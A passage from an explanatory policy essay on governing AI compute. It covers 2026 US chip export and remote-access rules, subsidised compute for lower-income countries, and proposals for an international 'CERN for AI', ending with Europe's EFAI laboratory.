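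Export controls also burden harmless users. As Sastry and colleagues point out, the controls target countries and organizations, not particular uses, so a Chinese company that develops cancer drugs needs the same permission as one that designs weapons. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show users of a social network or online shop, on the grounds that they pose less of a threat. A social network can therefore rank videos on a large rented cluster without the data center needing a license, but a medical company of the same nationality can't count on the same exemption.

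Controls also cost American chipmakers revenue and risk retaliation. China has restricted exports of raw materials used in chipmaking. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to the measures now before Congress.

The largest long-term drawback of export controls may be that they help build a rival chip industry. When Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they buy Chinese ones, which gives local manufacturers money and experience. Sastry and colleagues cite an advanced chip made in China for Huawei phones, which increased this concern. They also note the counterargument that China was pursuing independence long before 2022. The controls clearly didn't create that ambition, but they give Chinese companies a stronger commercial reason to support it.

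A separate Chinese supply chain would reduce American influence over AI for any later purpose, including a possible safety agreement. Selling China somewhat older chips, as the January rule allows, weakens its incentive to build that supply chain but gives Chinese developers more compute now. Which danger is greater depends largely on how soon China could make competitive chips in quantity and how soon AI systems become dangerous. If dangerous systems come first, denying China chips early makes more sense.

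Evasion weakens the case for denying chips to buyers, because it leaves honest customers restricted while determined ones still get them. Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that in late November 2026, US investigators were examining whether companies had illegally rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms. Documents also showed that the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Members of both parties wanted tighter limits.

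In early December, Congress was close to imposing new export controls on AI chips. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to add three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of the bills would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the package. The public seemed to favor such limits. In a survey released the same day, 57 percent supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 percent opposed them, IANS reported in *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

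#### How the new rule compares with the proposed guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for controls on compute. Governments should exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, protect privacy, and act in advance only against harms too large to remedy afterwards. They should also review their thresholds at least once a year and give the people affected legal protections.

The remote-access rule does well on scale, since no ordinary consumer rents 760 data-center chips. It also does fairly well on privacy. Data centers must investigate who owns their customers, but they mostly collect information about businesses, and Sastry and colleagues think checks on large buyers place almost no burden on consumers. Of the harms the Bureau lists, weapons of mass destruction clearly justify acting in advance, but disinformation is a weaker justification because it includes everything from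 election interference to petty fraud.

Regular review will matter because the threshold is a fixed number. A chip with twice the H100's score would halve the permitted cluster to about 380 chips, with the same total processing power. The limit might need to fall as better algorithms let that cluster train more capable models, or rise as ordinary businesses need more compute. Washington has revised its policy twice in 2026, but frequent changes don't replace a scheduled review of whether the controls are working.

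The rule falls furthest short of the proposals on procedure. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to give notice of new controls and take comments, with whistleblower protections, advisory boards and public reports on the regulator's work. The November rule took effect on the day the government published it, with comments open until January 19, 2027. The January rule also took effect immediately, and according to its text, export-control law exempts it from the usual requirements for advance notice and public participation. Advance notice would give buyers time to stockpile chips, but without it, a data center operator who thinks the Bureau has set the threshold in the wrong place can object only after the rule applies.

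## Sharing compute between countries

A government can also make compute easier for other countries to get, which is called positive redistribution. A few countries, mostly rich, host the vast majority of the big cloud companies' AI data centers. Sastry and colleagues think wider access could reduce global inequality and help lower-income countries develop their own AI. Its effect on AI governance is less clear. They cite one argument that wider access would make AI development more visible and so help countries coordinate, and another that coordination gets harder as more states acquire large amounts of compute.

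### Access for lower-income countries

Shipping chips to a country is usually a poor way to give it compute. A large data center also needs reliable power, water and specialized staff, which many lower-income countries can't supply quickly. By the figures given earlier, 5,000 H100s draw more than 6 megawatts before cooling. Two years in a warehouse without a power connection would reduce their value by 40 to 50 percent relative to new chips.

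Sastry and colleagues propose three other routes. The quickest is to reserve part of an existing data center and sell the time to users in lower-income countries at a discount. Several countries could also build a shared facility, which would take years but would spread the risk and bring economies of scale. Long-term technical and financial support would let countries build and run data centers themselves, much as international programs already help with civilian nuclear power and seabed mining.

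Suppose the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster reserves 5 percent of it for a year and halves an assumed market price of $2 per chip-hour:

- 5,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 43.8 million chip-hours
- 43.8 million × $2 × 0.5 ≈ $44 million in subsidy

At the $5.60 per chip-hour assumed in early 2024, the subsidy would be about $123 million. Both figures hold only if the owner could have rented out every hour at full price, so the real cost is lower if some chips would otherwise have been idle.

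The reserved time would cover almost 1,100 projects of 40,000 chip-hours each, the size of the NERSC award described earlier. But each project would still pay $40,000, which may be too much for a university in a poor country. With a 90 percent discount, each would pay $8,000 and the total subsidy would rise to about $79 million. The operator would also have to check who uses the time, since a company in a rich country could claim the discount through a local partner.

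With reserved time, the host country keeps the machine and can switch it off. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, raises the same problem for richer countries that rely on foreign AI, since the supplier can withdraw access at any time and foreign law governs the data. A shared facility in the region would avoid much of this. Researchers who had already trained models on reserved time would be better prepared to run one, so it makes sense to offer the time now and also start building the facility.

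Sastry and colleagues admit that sharing compute can conflict with keeping it secure. A government that worries about misuse or smuggling will prefer to keep chips in countries whose institutions can supervise them. Those countries tend to be richer, so this preference excludes poorer countries and widens the gap between the two groups. Similarly, under the US export rule of November 2026, a Brazilian university may have to wait for a license because of the risk of smuggling.

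Some lower-income countries can already supervise compute well, and Sastry and his co-authors want to help others develop the ability. In the meantime, reserving computing time for people in other countries eases the conflict between sharing compute and supervising it, because they can use the chips while the chips stay under strong oversight. The operator would still have to judge foreign projects from a distance.

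The US think tank CNAS (2025) recommends sharing AI applications rather than compute, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute. That could suit a hospital that needs a diagnostic tool and does not want to train a model. But CNAS also wants to make the United States the "AI partner of choice", and countries that accepted the offer would become more dependent on American suppliers.

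### Four versions of a CERN for AI

Countries can also pay jointly for a facility that none of them would build alone. The usual model is CERN, which dates from 1954. Sastry and colleagues also mention the International Space Station and the fusion project ITER, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, as examples of cooperation between rivals. They describe four purposes that a "CERN for AI" could have:

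- general computing, with machine time for any large AI research project;
- frontier models, trained safely and for broadly shared benefit;
- public-good applications, such as clean energy and medical research;
- safety research, to improve people's ability to understand and control AI systems.

A general computing facility would be like NAIRR but shared by several countries. A frontier project would need far more compute, and would add another developer of potentially dangerous models unless existing developers joined it.

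A safety project could manage with less compute, but would depend on companies for the models it studied. Chatham House, the London think tank, warns that such a project might learn about problems late and struggle to attract researchers who want to work with the newest systems. It might also separate safety researchers from the companies whose work they need to watch. But an international body might be well placed to negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them, which no single company could do.

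### What members would pay for and receive

Countries can save money by training a model together, because training is a large fixed cost. If a model costs $2 billion to train, ten countries could pay $200 million each. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country could then run it on as many chips as its own population needs.

Sastry and colleagues also argue that an international project would be more legitimate than a company for making decisions that could affect all of humanity. They have in mind a project with democratically accountable members from every region, so one run by a few rich countries would have a weaker claim to legitimacy.

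The project could also halt before a new phase if any participant had serious safety concerns. CERN's voting rules wouldn't guarantee this, because each member state has one vote and a simple majority decides. In a project with ten members, a worried country would need five others to agree. Giving each member a veto would protect that country better, but would also let any member block the project for unrelated reasons. A halt would slow the development of the most advanced AI only if the project were ahead of everyone else.

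The project could keep the finished model's weights and let people send queries from every member country, transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, or publish them once better models had made them less dangerous. To run a model independently, as the OECD article proposes, members need the weights. Each country would then need a site that could keep out spies, and Sastry and colleagues call secure transfer "an extremely challenging problem". The weights would be easier to protect if the project kept them, but members would then depend on whoever ran the project.

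There are also arguments for sharing the benefits with countries outside the project. Everyone bears some of the risk from AI, and people all over the world created the data that developers use to train it. But Sastry and colleagues note that many international agreements are better understood as deals. They describe the Nagoya Protocol, roughly, as compensation for access to genetic resources.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), one of Sastry's co-authors, proposes tying the sharing of AI's benefits to safety commitments, using President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech as a model. Under such a deal, a country might accept safety rules in return for compute or access to models, and lose the access if it broke the rules. But a country with no prospect of building dangerous AI has little to offer in exchange, so the poorest countries might get the least.

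### Could rivals build trust step by step?

Sastry and colleagues suggest that a CERN for AI could eventually ease an arms race. Rival countries would start with small investments and take turns increasing them, and a country could withhold its next payment if it became worried. They argue that the larger the joint investments, the less likely a participant is to be hiding a project of similar size.

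Suppose two rival governments can each afford to spend $50 billion a year on AI compute. If each pays $10 billion into the joint project, the project has $20 billion and each government still has $40 billion for a secret one. If each pays $40 billion, the joint project has $80 billion and a secret one has at most $10 billion. The argument therefore works only once each side contributes most of what it could spend. The early payments provide little assurance but also put little at risk.

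Even the later payments provide assurance only if each government knows what the other can afford. A government might find more money or take over chips that private companies have already bought. A secret project might also need less compute than the joint one. If better algorithms halve the compute required for a given ability every year, a secret project with an eighth of the joint budget could match the joint project's current model in three years, or sooner if its staff brought home techniques from the joint project.

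Step-by-step investment can't replace inspection, so participants would need a separate way to look for hidden data centers. Large clusters would be easier to find because of their size and power use.

### One project or several?

A successful frontier project could give an international organization more power than almost any before it. The worst case Sastry and colleagues describe is that centralizing AI makes it easier for an oppressive government to monopolize it. They also acknowledge that there is no widespread agreement on how to govern such a body. Chatham House suggests CERN's council as a template, because equal votes prevent any one state from dominating. But a country that pays 40 percent of the costs may not accept the same vote as one that pays 1 percent.

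A single project might be easier to secure. If five developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of having a dangerous model stolen, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one has a model stolen is almost 10 percent. But separate groups may find more safety methods. If three teams try independent methods that each have a 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 78 percent. Sastry and his co-authors mention this possible benefit of parallel work, which depends on the successful team sharing its method.

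A joint project could get some of the benefit of competition by funding competing safety teams at one well-guarded site. Five rival companies would find it harder to match the security of a single site. Safety and security are therefore modest reasons to prefer one project, but the danger of concentrated power may outweigh them.

### From an idea to a plan

The biggest obstacle, according to Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, is the lack of a detailed plan that suits the interests of companies and governments. Miles Brundage, another co-author of the 2024 report, was then at OpenAI and has since left. He outlines his own plan, in which a small but growing coalition would:

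1. develop highly secure chips and data centers;
2. speed up safety research and agree on how to build more capable systems safely;
3. train systems well beyond human intelligence;
4. distribute smaller versions of them around the world.

Security comes first because without it, thieves would probably steal whatever the partners created by pooling their knowledge. Brundage suggests companies might start by sharing a site's power supply and guards while keeping their own chips. That seems achievable, since each company would save money without revealing much. The later steps require leading developers to combine their most valuable work, and in describing them, he assumes that the main companies and governments are willing.

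The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has designed a European version. Reddel and Pataki estimated in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that it would probably need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two graphics processors, to compete with leading companies by 2026. The project would house the superchips on at most five campuses linked by fast connections.

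*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at €30 to €35 billion over the first three years and supplies much of the missing institutional detail. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries might join later with more limited access to sensitive technology. Member countries would keep ultimate control, and two independent expert boards would advise them. Reddel and Pataki would also pay members dividends from commercial models. The dividends would reward the taxpayers who fund the project but offer lower-income countries nothing directly.

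*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for a wider group of mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers". The University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the blueprint, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio. The blueprint puts the US share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. Other countries can rely on American or Chinese AI and risk losing access to it, or use less AI and fall behind.

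Abecassis and colleagues think bridge powers could probably train frontier models within a few years by pooling their existing and planned machines, but would need much more money to keep up afterwards. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 graphics processors. If each matched an H100 and Jupiter ran nothing else, it could repeat GPT-4's training in about 33 days. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and scientists also need Jupiter for other work.

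The blueprint also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who moved to California years ago, so it doesn't show how many of these potential recruits would join a project.

Countries could pool machines without sending their data abroad. In federated learning, each center trains on its own data and sends the others only the resulting changes to the model, which they combine. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on such techniques. However, training slows down when distant machines have to exchange large updates often.

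A frontier project run by bridge powers could also intensify competition, which can push developers to neglect safety. Abecassis and colleagues want the project to compete on reliability, because many valuable industries need AI they can trust. That would help if customers paid enough for reliability to make up for any lag in performance.

### Should a treaty come first?

Some AI safety advocates consider a CERN for AI a distraction. They argue that a new laboratory can control only its own work, while the greatest danger comes from developers that are already ahead. The laboratory could greatly improve safety if those developers paused and merged into it, but the advocates think this is unlikely. They would start with a treaty banning the most dangerous kinds of AI development, then set up a verification body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

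If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, it is better to put a treaty ahead of a shared laboratory, because a treaty could bind the leading developers. But a treaty would need the agreement of the United States and China, and inspectors would need ways to check AI systems without exposing their secrets, a problem that Brundage also considers unsolved. A group of mid-sized countries can open a laboratory without permission from either power. If the laboratory worked on safety, it could develop some of the inspection methods that a treaty would require. It would contribute much less if it were set up to catch up with American companies.

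### What Europe has funded

By late 2026, European governments were backing new data centers and a joint laboratory. In July, the EU opened a €30 billion call for bids to build up to seven "gigafactories" (very large AI data centers). According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, only about €1 billion was committed, and the chips would still be American. The OECD article's forecast of five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027 now looks optimistic.

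In October, the European Commission launched RAISE, which asks companies and foundations to donate computing capacity, models and other resources to researchers. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to pledge, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

The closest thing to a CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on December 2, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It combines public computing time with private investment. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Total initial funding exceeds €1 billion,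 and the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

Telecompaper describes EFAI as a frontier laboratory that should reduce reliance on American and Chinese companies. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) emphasizes open, nonprofit research into new designs, such as models of the physical world. Neither describes EFAI mainly as a safety project.

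Le Fil IA, whose articles AI agents write and publish without prior human review, puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running around the clock. The 200,000 superchips in the Centre for Future Generations' design would provide about 35 times as many hours. EFAI is therefore better suited to testing new designs than to competing to train the largest models. At the price and discount in the earlier example, reserving 5 percent of EFAI's time for researchers in lower-income countries would cost about $5 million a year.
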